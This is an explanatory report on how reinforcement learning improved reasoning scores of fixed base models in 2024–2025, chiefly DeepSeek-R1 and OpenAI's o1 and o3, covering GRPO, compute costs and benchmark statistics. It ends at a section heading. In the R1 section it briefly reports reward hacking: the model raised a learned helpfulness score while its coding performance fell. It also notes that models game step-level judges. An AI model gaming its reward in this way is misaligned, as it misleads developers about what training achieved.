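# Capability Gains from Reinforcement Learning on Fixed Base Models, 2024–2025

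## What a gain on a fixed base model is, and how to recognise one

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by choosing tokens one after another. Developers train such a model in phases. The first and longest is pretraining, which produces the base model. Between September 2024 and the end of 2025, several developers reported large jumps in mathematics, science and programming scores, which they credited mainly to reinforcement learning, a later phase they applied to a model they had already pretrained. The best-known cases are OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

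Such a jump is a fixed-base gain if the old and new models start from the same base model, with no further pretraining or mid-training (a shorter phase that continues pretraining on selected data) in between. The distinction matters because pretraining is slow. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) examines a scenario in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates without any growth in hardware. One of the main obstacles it discusses is training time, since pretraining the most powerful systems takes several months. If large gains come without new pretraining, AI systems that improve AI software don't have to wait months for each new base model. It is hard to tell from headline scores whether the gains of 2024 and 2025 came that way, partly because many developers disclose little about their training, and partly because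 people use the term "base model" loosely.

### How developers make a language model

Pretraining begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, are random. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developer then runs trillions of tokens of text through the network and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. Every token counts the same, whatever its quality. The resulting base model has broad knowledge of language and the world, but it responds to a prompt by continuing the text, so it may well follow an exam question with more exam questions.

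Mid-training is further next-token training on selected data, though the term has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) places it between pretraining and post-training in both computation and data, and says the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. According to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025), the data typically mixes specialised material, such as code and mathematics, with general text. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 10 trillion tokens of pretraining for Microsoft's Phi-4, followed by 250 billion of mid-training and 8 billion of supervised fine-tuning.

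Supervised fine-tuning is a form of post-training, which is all training after the base model is finished. The model learns to respond to requests by imitating example answers that the developer has chosen, with the same training objective as in pretraining. If the example answers come from another model, usually a stronger one, the process is called distillation.

Reinforcement learning replaces the examples with the model's own attempts. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model that predicts people's preferences. The gains discussed here come mostly from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which works where a program can check the result, either by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running tests on the code. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each question. Training then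 makes above-average attempts more probable and below-average attempts less so. The weight on each attempt is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that question about how to get it right.

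The Allen Institute for AI has published enough about Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion weights, to work out how much compute each training phase used. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives these figures for the final training runs of Olmo 3's reasoning version, in hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

| Phase | What the model trains on | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
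| Pretraining | Web pages, academic papers, code | 1,050,000 |
| Mid-training | Selected text, rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning | 29,000 |
| Long-context extension | Long documents | 23,500 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers with long reasoning | 18,000 |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | 700 |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempts | 96,000 |

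Reinforcement learning thus took about 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports about 47 days for all training through long-context extension, including a day and a half of mid-training. Post-training took about nine days, about five of which went to the final reinforcement-learning runs. After the release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and published the improved model as Olmo 3.1 Think. This is about as clean an example of a gain on a fixed base model as one can find. Post-training took an even smaller share in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, or just under two months on 2,048 chips, and only 5,000 for post-training. Those post-training hours cover V3 itself, not R1.

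Counting only the final runs understates the compute used in the later phases of training, because developers try many recipes before they settle on one. With experiments and failed runs included, Morrison and colleagues count about 1.4 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for the whole Olmo 3 family, against 4.1 million for pretraining. The ratio is about a third, rather than the tenth that final runs alone suggest. A developer with a working recipe can run the reinforcement learning phase in days or weeks, but finding the recipe takes much more compute.

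### What the scores measure

After RLVR, models usually write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before the final answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. Writing this text uses inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers. Ten attempts at a problem use ten times as much as one, and an answer of 10,000 tokens uses at least ten times as much as an answer of 1,000. RL compute is the computation the developer uses for the reinforcement-learning phase, and most of it also goes to generating text. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model, Morrison and colleagues attribute 87% of the energy used in preference tuning and reinforcement learning to generating the attempts.

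Three scoring methods recur in the literature, and one invented example can illustrate them all. A model tries a problem eight times. It gives the right answer, 204, three times, the wrong answer 197 twice, and three other wrong answers once each.

- Pass@1 is the average share of problems solved in a single attempt; this problem contributes 3/8, or 37.5%.
- Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts; under pass@8 this problem counts as solved.
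- Majority vote takes the most common final answer; here it returns 204 and is right, but had the model written 197 four times, it would have been wrong.

Pass@k climbs quickly with k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Real models also show wide gaps between pass@1 and pass@k. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, averages 43.8% over eight attempts at a 2024 mathematics contest, while its pass@8 is 76.7%. Training that makes occasional successes dependable would raise pass@1 a lot but might teach the model nothing new. Researchers call this elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already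 had.

Five benchmarks carry most of the claims:

- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong school students, with 30 problems a year over two papers and a whole number as each answer.
- GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, at a level that calls for graduate training in the subject.
- Codeforces is a website for programming contests, and a model's result there usually takes the form of a rating on the scale the site uses for people.
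- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source software projects; the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- ARC-AGI consists of puzzles on coloured grids, where the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid.

### Four checks on a claimed gain

The two models being compared must have started from the same weights, which a shared name, a shared size or the word "base" does not establish. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists ten open models trained with reinforcement learning. For seven of them, the "base" is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a Qwen model already fine-tuned on R1's answers, so much of what those seven can do came from R1 before their own reinforcement learning began. The Olmo team uses the name Olmo 3 Base for the model after mid-training. Neither usage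 is dishonest, but neither is what "base model" should mean in a claim about skipping pretraining.

The easiest thing to miss is mid-training, or training on distilled data, between the base model and the reinforcement-learned one. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* that mid-training improves mathematics, coding and reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually gets the credit for these same abilities. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and reasoning traces into their mid-training data to prepare the model for what came next. Their mid-training took only a day and a half, so a short interval between two releases cannot rule it out. They also warn about open-weight models whose developers keep the training data private, because if the mid-training data contains the test problems, reinforcement learning with spurious rewards can raise the score as much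 as reinforcement learning with correct ones.

The choice of baseline can make a gain look larger or smaller. A raw base model has not learned to follow instructions or to put its answer where the grader looks for it, so part of any improvement over it comes from better formatting. Ettinger and colleagues point to earlier work in which fixing the prompt template helped more than the reinforcement learning did. The chat model that the developer released is closer to what users had before, but it can already contain some of the gain. DeepSeek, for example, distilled reasoning from its R1 series into the chat version of V3, so comparing R1 with that version understates the improvement. It is best to have both comparisons, but if there is only one, the reader should at least know which it is.

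The amount of text the new model writes per answer also affects its score. Attempts during Olmo 3's reinforcement learning averaged over 10,000 tokens. Late in the training of R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, the company doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the score and the length of the answers jumped together. A higher score can therefore reflect a better model, longer answers, or, most often, some of each. One fair test gives the old model the same number of tokens per question, for example by letting it make many short attempts and taking the majority vote. A gain that comes with longer answers is still real, because the model learned in training to use a long chain of thought, but a report of the score should also give the number of tokens per answer.

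### How much thirty problems can show

A gain can pass all four checks and still be luck. AIME, for example, has only 30 problems, which can be treated as a random draw from all the problems the setters might have chosen. For a score p on n problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 80%, that is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points. Averaging over many attempts at each problem removes the luck of the single attempt and can lower the standard error, but it cannot remove the luck of which problems were chosen. If a model always solves the same 24 problems and always fails the other 6, averaging doesn't lower the standard error at all, so 7 points is roughly the upper limit at this score.

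R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. Each score has a standard error of at most 7 or 8 points, so the difference has a standard error of about 10 points if the errors are independent, and usually less when both scores come from the same problems. The 62-point rise is six times that 10-point error, so it was not luck. A one-point lead, such as 80% against 79%, is less than a third of one problem and is not evidence of a real difference.

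Scores also vary between runs, which matters when a developer reports only one or a few. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that governs the choice of tokens, and found a spread of 5 to 15 percentage points in pass@1, widest on the smallest tests. Changing the sampling temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is, moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. They recommend averaging over at least ten runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) calls accuracy comparisons on the 30 questions of AIME 2025 questionable because most rest on a single pass. Pass@k varies with the seed too. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, the pass@8 of Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2026 is 53.3%, 56.7% or 66.7%, depending on the seed.

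Run-to-run variation can account for all of a smaller gain. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested recent 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, the improvements over DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B fell entirely within that model's run-to-run variation. They also found that models trained by reinforcement learning did markedly worse on the newer AIME 2025, which suggests overfitting to the older test. Standard errors don't account for overfitting, so even a 60-point gain is worth checking on problems that appeared after training ended.

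## DeepSeek-R1, the best-documented case

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1. Both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which is also the base of V3, a chat model the company had released a month earlier. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. It published the models' weights, the training recipe, the scores after each stage and the cost. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature*, is the peer-reviewed account.

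R1-Zero is a better test than R1 of how much reinforcement learning improves a fixed base model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, so no intermediate fine-tuning or mid-training could have contributed to the gain.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

V3-Base has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Since a base model only continues text, DeepSeek placed each training question inside a short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks a problem through and then answers it, with the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. DeepSeek deliberately left out any advice on how to reason, to see which habits the training would produce without it.

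Fixed rules score the 16 attempts at each question, with 1 point for a correct answer in mathematics and 0 for a wrong one. Using the tags correctly earns a separate format reward. *DeepSeek-R1* says no neural network judged these attempts because, over a long run, a model tends to find ways of scoring well with a learned judge without solving the problem. Relying on rules also limited which questions DeepSeek could use. It excluded mathematical proofs, for example, because a program can't easily tell a correct one from a wrong one. That left about 80,000 reasoning questions in mathematics, code, science and logic for the R1 models. This is tiny next to the pretraining data, and the model wrote nearly all the text it learned from during reinforcement learning.

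Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, turns scores into weight changes. It calculates an advantage, A_i, for each attempt i by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If the model solves a hard question in 2 of its 16 attempts, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. On an easy question with 14 correct attempts, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.38 and each wrong one about −2.65. Rarer outcomes therefore get larger advantages, whether positive or negative. The positive advantages in a group add up to 8 when half the attempts succeed, 5.3 when two do, and zero when all or none do. If no attempt is correct, the format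 reward may still distinguish well-formatted attempts from badly formatted ones, but the model gets no signal about the mathematics.

GRPO then adjusts the weights to increase this quantity:

average over the 16 attempts of min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·KL

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The update raises ρ_i for good attempts and lowers it for bad ones. The clip removes any further benefit to the objective from raising ρ_i above 1 + ε or lowering it below 1 − ε, to keep a single batch from changing the model too much. KL measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for this drift. During long runs DeepSeek periodically replaces the reference copy with the latest model, so the penalty slows the drift but the model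 can still end up far from the base.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size to predict rewards. GRPO does without this network by using the group's mean reward instead. However, GRPO does not seem to be the main reason for the result. When DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO at its usual setting did much worse than GRPO but came close after some tuning.

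The base model has more influence on whether the method works at all. If it solves a question 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99^16) of containing a correct one. The other 85% of groups give no information about how to reach the answer. At a 5% success rate, 56% of groups contain a correct attempt. At 15.6%, V3-Base's average on AIME 2024, about 93% would if all questions were equally hard. Because difficulty varies, many questions provide no signal at first and begin to help only after the model has improved on easier ones.

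### What reinforcement learning alone achieved

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps (weight updates). Majority voting raised the final model's score to 86.7%. Accuracy improved most on the hardest problems. On MATH, a set of contest problems in five levels of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90% to 95% on the three easiest levels and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

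The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "mistake", "check" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between training steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek had not trained the model on examples of such self-correction. Attempts that contained it presumably succeeded more often, and that would have been enough for GRPO to make self-correction more common.

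Late in the run, at step 8,200, the score and response length jumped when the researchers doubled the length limit. Some attempts had presumably been reaching the old limit before they produced an answer. An unknown part of the 62-point gain comes from this change. DeepSeek's first preprint describes the growth in thinking time as an intrinsic development, not one caused by outside adjustment, which may be true for most of the run but not for this jump.

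The first preprint also gave a lower final score, 71.0%, compared with 77.9% in the revised paper and in Guo and colleagues. The cause is unclear. A later checkpoint could explain both this difference and the rise in the GPQA Diamond score from 73.3% to 75.8%, but it would be unlikely to reproduce the scores on MATH-500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), Codeforces and LiveCodeBench (a test made of recent programming-contest problems), which are identical in both versions. The gain is 55 points even with the lower figure, so the choice makes little difference to the argument.

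R1-Zero did not improve on V3-Base in every respect. It mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which people found hard to read. On IF-Eval, a test of following explicit formatting instructions, V3-Base scored 58.6% and R1-Zero 46.6%. The only formatting instruction that the training rewarded R1-Zero for following was to use the tags.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1 was DeepSeek's attempt to keep the reasoning and repair the rest. The company named the intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

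DeepSeek began with a few thousand example solutions. It sampled them from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, had V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, and had people check the result. Fine-tuning V3-Base on these examples produced Dev1, which followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek attributes the low score to the small number of examples. It then trained Dev1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, and the resulting model, Dev2, recovered to 74.0%.

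Next, DeepSeek used the model from this reinforcement-learning stage to write solutions to a large set of questions and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers, translation and software work, many of them from V3's own fine-tuning data. The full set has 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, or about 0.03% of the number used to pretrain V3-Base. DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on this set rather than continuing from Dev2, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes. The resulting model, Dev3, scored 78.1% on AIME.

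R1's weights therefore do not come from R1-Zero or Dev2. Any gains from their reinforcement learning reached R1 as text, through distillation, with no apparent loss on AIME. R1 still counts as a fixed-base gain because the models that generated its reasoning examples had the same base. A small exception is that an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, generated many of V3's non-reasoning examples, but these are unlikely to have improved R1's mathematics much.

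A final round of reinforcement learning, on both reasoning tasks and general requests, turned Dev3 into R1. Rules cannot score general requests, so DeepSeek trained reward models to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model led to reward hacking, which the team had avoided with R1-Zero. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell, because the model was learning to raise its helpfulness score at the expense of its reasoning. DeepSeek's remedy was to stop training early, and it limits reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps on tasks without a reliable reward signal. The company considers scaling the method to such tasks an open problem.

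The scores in *DeepSeek-R1* show what each stage contributed. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The Codeforces row is a rating, and the other rows are percentages.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
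|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 |
| IF-Eval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
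| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 scores less than one problem higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and it scores lower on GPQA Diamond. The longer pipeline mostly made the model usable. The exception is competitive programming, where the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the last round, about as much as in all the earlier stages between R1-Zero and Dev3, although DeepSeek describes that round's improvements in code and mathematics as marginal.

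### How far R1 is ahead of V3

V3 and R1 share a base model and differ only in post-training, so most people compare the first and last columns. The AIME score doubles, from 39.2% to 79.8%, and the Codeforces rating rises by almost 900 points. The SWE-bench Verified score rises by only 7 points. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because running a real project's tests takes a long time. SWE-bench Verified is also the closest of these benchmarks to an AI developer's everyday work, so the small gain there matters for any argument about AI systems that improve AI systems.

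R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 20.1% for V3-Base. This is a little surprising, because reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles supplies almost no facts of the kind SimpleQA tests. The base model probably already contained the facts, and thinking before answering made them easier to retrieve, so the gain looks like elicitation. It is harder to determine whether the mathematics gain is also elicitation, and researchers have mostly studied that question through pass@k.

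R1's lead over V3 understates the gain from reinforcement learning, because V3 already contains some of that gain. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says that an internal R1 model generated the reasoning data for V3's post-training. DeepSeek used this data to train expert models for individual fields, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and those models then generated the training examples for V3. When DeepSeek tested such data on the older V2.5, the MATH-500 score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% and the LiveCodeBench score from 31.1% to 37.4%, while the average answer on MATH-500 doubled in length to about 1,500 tokens.

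The length limits, by contrast, favour R1. V3 was limited to 8,192 tokens per answer in its own report, while R1 could use 32,768. DeepSeek probably reused the older V3 scores without rerunning the tests, since its two reports give identical scores for AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified. A higher limit would help V3 only on problems where it ran out of space, and it usually writes short answers. Comparing R1-Zero with V3-Base at the start of the run avoids both problems and shows an even larger gain.

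DeepSeek partly tested whether more tokens alone would close the gap. On 366 problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model without such reasoning training, solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. With 16 attempts and a majority vote, GPT-4o used more tokens in total than R1 but hardly improved. On AIME 2024, even 64 attempts raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The result suggests that many short independent attempts are a poor substitute for one long attempt in which the model can notice and fix its errors. However, V3 would have been the right model for this test, since GPT-4o has a different base and is much weaker at mathematics.

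### Days of training, months of research

DeepSeek calculated its costs by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, the Nvidia chip it used. The first two rows come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and the rest from *DeepSeek-R1*.

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3-Base: extension to long documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
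| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The three R1 items total 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000. The base model cost about $5.6 million, and turning V3-Base into R1 took about 5% as many GPU-hours as making V3-Base. Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same machines. Together the two runs took less than twelve days, while pretraining took just under two months on four times as many GPUs.

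As with Olmo 3, the final runs were only part of the work. The team was already running this kind of reinforcement learning on another company's 7-billion-parameter model before OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, at least four months before R1 came out. It prepared for the large runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, whose hours are missing from the table. V3's cost figure also excludes earlier research and experiments. The team tried two well-known methods that failed. It tried a reward model that scores each step of the reasoning, but found it hard to define a step, judge whether it was correct, and stop the model from gaming the judge. It also tried tree search in the style of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. But there are vastly more ways to continue a text than moves on a board, and the team could not train a good enough judge of half-finished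 answers.

The release dates are also a poor guide to speed because the R1 and V3 projects overlapped. R1 appeared about a month after V3, but V3's post-training used an internal R1 model that existed by December 2024, and much of the research for R1 took place on other base models. A team can therefore develop a recipe on one model without waiting for the next to be pretrained, then apply it to the new model within days, though the twelve days would have been of little use without the preceding months of research.

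### What the base model had already seen

The gain from reinforcement learning on a fixed base model can depend heavily on that model's training data. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text, even in the last part of pretraining, when developers often bring in selected data. However, it found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have indirectly picked up some of their abilities. The data also included a great deal of mathematics and code, with many worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that this exposure let the base model produce plausible attempts, from which reinforcement learning could select.

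To test how much this matters, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024, before o1 was public. Its training data therefore could not have included o1 output. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version Alibaba had fine-tuned to follow instructions. So reinforcement learning can produce a sizeable gain without any text from an earlier reasoning model. However, the training data may have included ordinary worked solutions by GPT-4 and similar systems, which had been spreading across the web for more than a year. The model's final AIME 2024 score was also only slightly above the 15.6% from which R1-Zero started, so the experiment can't show how much of the much larger gain on V3-Base depended on such text. DeepSeek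 gives July 2024 as the cutoff for V3-Base's knowledge, which is further evidence against the use of o1 output.

Test problems may also have leaked into the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. For post-training, it took mathematics questions only from competitions before 2023. DeepSeek acknowledges that the filter does not catch paraphrases. AIME 2024 took place in February 2024, so reworded discussions of its problems could have entered the base model's training data before the July cutoff.

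The best check for leakage is a test that the model cannot have seen. On AIME 2025, held after R1's release, R1 averaged 11.3 out of 15, or 75%, and V3 averaged 3.3, or 22%. The gap widened from 41 percentage points on AIME 2024 to 53, whereas it would have narrowed if R1's lead had come from memorised problems. With only 15 problems, each model's score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, but the gap is still more than three times the standard error of the difference. R1-Zero and R1 also beat V3 on a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, scoring 88.1% and 78.8% against 43.2%. Leakage may have added a few points to some of the scores, but it is not a credible explanation for the gain.

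### Smaller models, and the alternative of distillation

Early in the project, DeepSeek tried reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model and on a 16-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. As their answers got longer, the models began to repeat themselves and did not use the extra reasoning effectively. The method started to work with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek concludes that a raw base model must be large and capable for reinforcement learning to work on it.

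Size is probably only part of the explanation, since Qwen2-Math-7B also has 7 billion parameters and improved considerably. The most likely difference is its specialisation in mathematics, which would have made correct attempts common enough for GRPO to work with. That would be consistent with GRPO getting no signal about correctness from groups without a correct attempt, but DeepSeek did not publish a controlled comparison of the two 7-billion-parameter runs.

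A larger experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, another of Alibaba's base models. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for over 10,000 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 attempts, for a total of more than five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's pipeline, without reinforcement learning, and this distilled model scored 72.6%. It also scored higher on GPQA Diamond (62.1% to 55.0%) and LiveCodeBench (57.2% to 40.2%). Even a distilled 7-billion-parameter model, at 55.5%, beat the 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model on AIME.

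For a small model, then, imitating a strong reasoner takes less compute and works better than learning by trial and error. But this requires a strong reasoner to imitate, and in DeepSeek's experiments, creating one took the largest base model, on which similar training ended at 77.9% instead of 47.0%. The two runs differed in more than size, since Alibaba and DeepSeek pretrained their models on different data and R1-Zero had a higher length limit at the end. Still, the 31-point difference suggests that pretraining strongly affects how well a model can perform after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek expects that further progress may need both stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

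### The update of May 2025

DeepSeek published a new version, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025, according to SemiAnalysis's dating of the release note. It seems to build on the same base model as the original R1. NVIDIA's developer page, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base model, and The Decoder reports that the architecture did not change. VentureBeat writes that DeepSeek attributes the improvement to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training. R1-0528 has much less documentation than the original R1, so mid-training is harder to rule out.

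In DeepSeek's model card, accuracy on AIME 2025 rises from 70% for the original R1 to 87.5% for the updated model. The original R1 had scored 75% on the same contest in the earlier paper, which shows how much such scores can vary between evaluations. The average answer also grew from 12,000 tokens to 23,000, so each question used nearly twice as much inference compute. The published comparison does not separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better thinking.

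With 30 problems, a rise of 17.5 points is less than twice its standard error if the two scores are independent, so it would be weak evidence on its own. Scores on other tests also rose, however. LiveCodeBench went from 63.5% to 73.3%, according to VentureBeat, and GPQA Diamond went from 71.5% to 81.0%, according to Microsoft's *DeepSeek R1 0528*, a catalogue page that reproduces DeepSeek's figures. Some of the GPQA gain may come from a higher token limit. The old model's score is the same as in the original paper, which limited answers to 32,768 tokens, while the update was allowed 64,000.

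R1's SimpleQA score fell slightly, from 30.1% to 27.8%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, rose one point to 85.0%. Four more months of post-training work made R1 much better at hard problems with checkable answers but apparently added little to its knowledge.

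## OpenAI's o1 and o3, and what is known of their base model

OpenAI released a reasoning model four months before DeepSeek did, but it has disclosed far less about how it made its own. Neither its launch posts nor its later paper on programming contests names the base model of o1 or o3. It did publish scores, a few statements about what caused the gains, and each model's knowledge cutoff date. The cutoff dates suggest that o1 shares a base with GPT-4o and that the released o3 starts from slightly different weights than o1.

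### From GPT-4o to o3 in eleven months

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a general chat model, in May 2024. On 12 September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 and reported its scores, but users at first got only an early version, o1-preview. OpenAI's developer documentation page *o1* dates the finished version to 17 December. On 20 December, OpenAI announced scores for an unreleased version of o3, now called o3-preview. The o3 that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025 was a different version.

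OpenAI announced its first o3 scores 99 days after its first o1 scores. This interval is a poor guide to how long training took, since OpenAI may have begun work on o3 well before September.

In the table, AIME and GPQA scores are percentages for single attempts, with majority-vote scores over 64 attempts in brackets. The SWE-bench column shows the gain over the row above in percentage points, except in the last row, which shows the score itself.

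| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 (13.4) | 50.6 (56.1) | 808 | – |
| o1-preview | 44.6 (56.7) | 73.3 (78.3) | 1258 | +8.1 |
| o1 | 74.4 (83.3) | 77.3 (78.0) | 1673 | +8.6 |
| o3, early checkpoint | – | – | 2724 | +22.8 |
| o3, released | 91.6 | – | 2706 | 69.1% |

The SWE-bench gains and the early o3 rating come from OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). The last row comes from RankedAGI's *o3*, a page that collects published scores and is a weaker source than OpenAI. The page also lists 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, but that score probably belongs to o3-preview, so the table leaves it out.

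OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem, so none of the Codeforces ratings measures single attempts. Tools also affect the results. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to write and run code, and o3 used this ability to check its contest programs before submitting them. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 with a Python interpreter scored 98.4% on AIME 2025 in single attempts and 100% by majority vote of eight, but warns against comparing these figures with scores obtained without tools. RankedAGI lists 88.9% for the same contest, presumably without tools.

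The gains from GPT-4o to o1 varied by subject. On GPQA Diamond, the physics score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% and the chemistry score from 40.2% to 64.7%, while the biology score rose only from 61.6% to 69.2%. The benchmark has only 19 biology questions, so the biology result is weak evidence, but physics is also the subject in which long calculations help most. From o1-preview to o1, the AIME score rose by 30 points and the GPQA score by four. On HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 practical programming projects, o1 scored 63.9%, three points more than o1-preview.

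On AIME, o1-preview's majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem scored 18 points lower than a single attempt by o1, so voting did not make up for o1's extra training. Voting was enough on GPQA, where o1-preview's majority vote scored one point higher than a single attempt by o1.

### What OpenAI said about the cause

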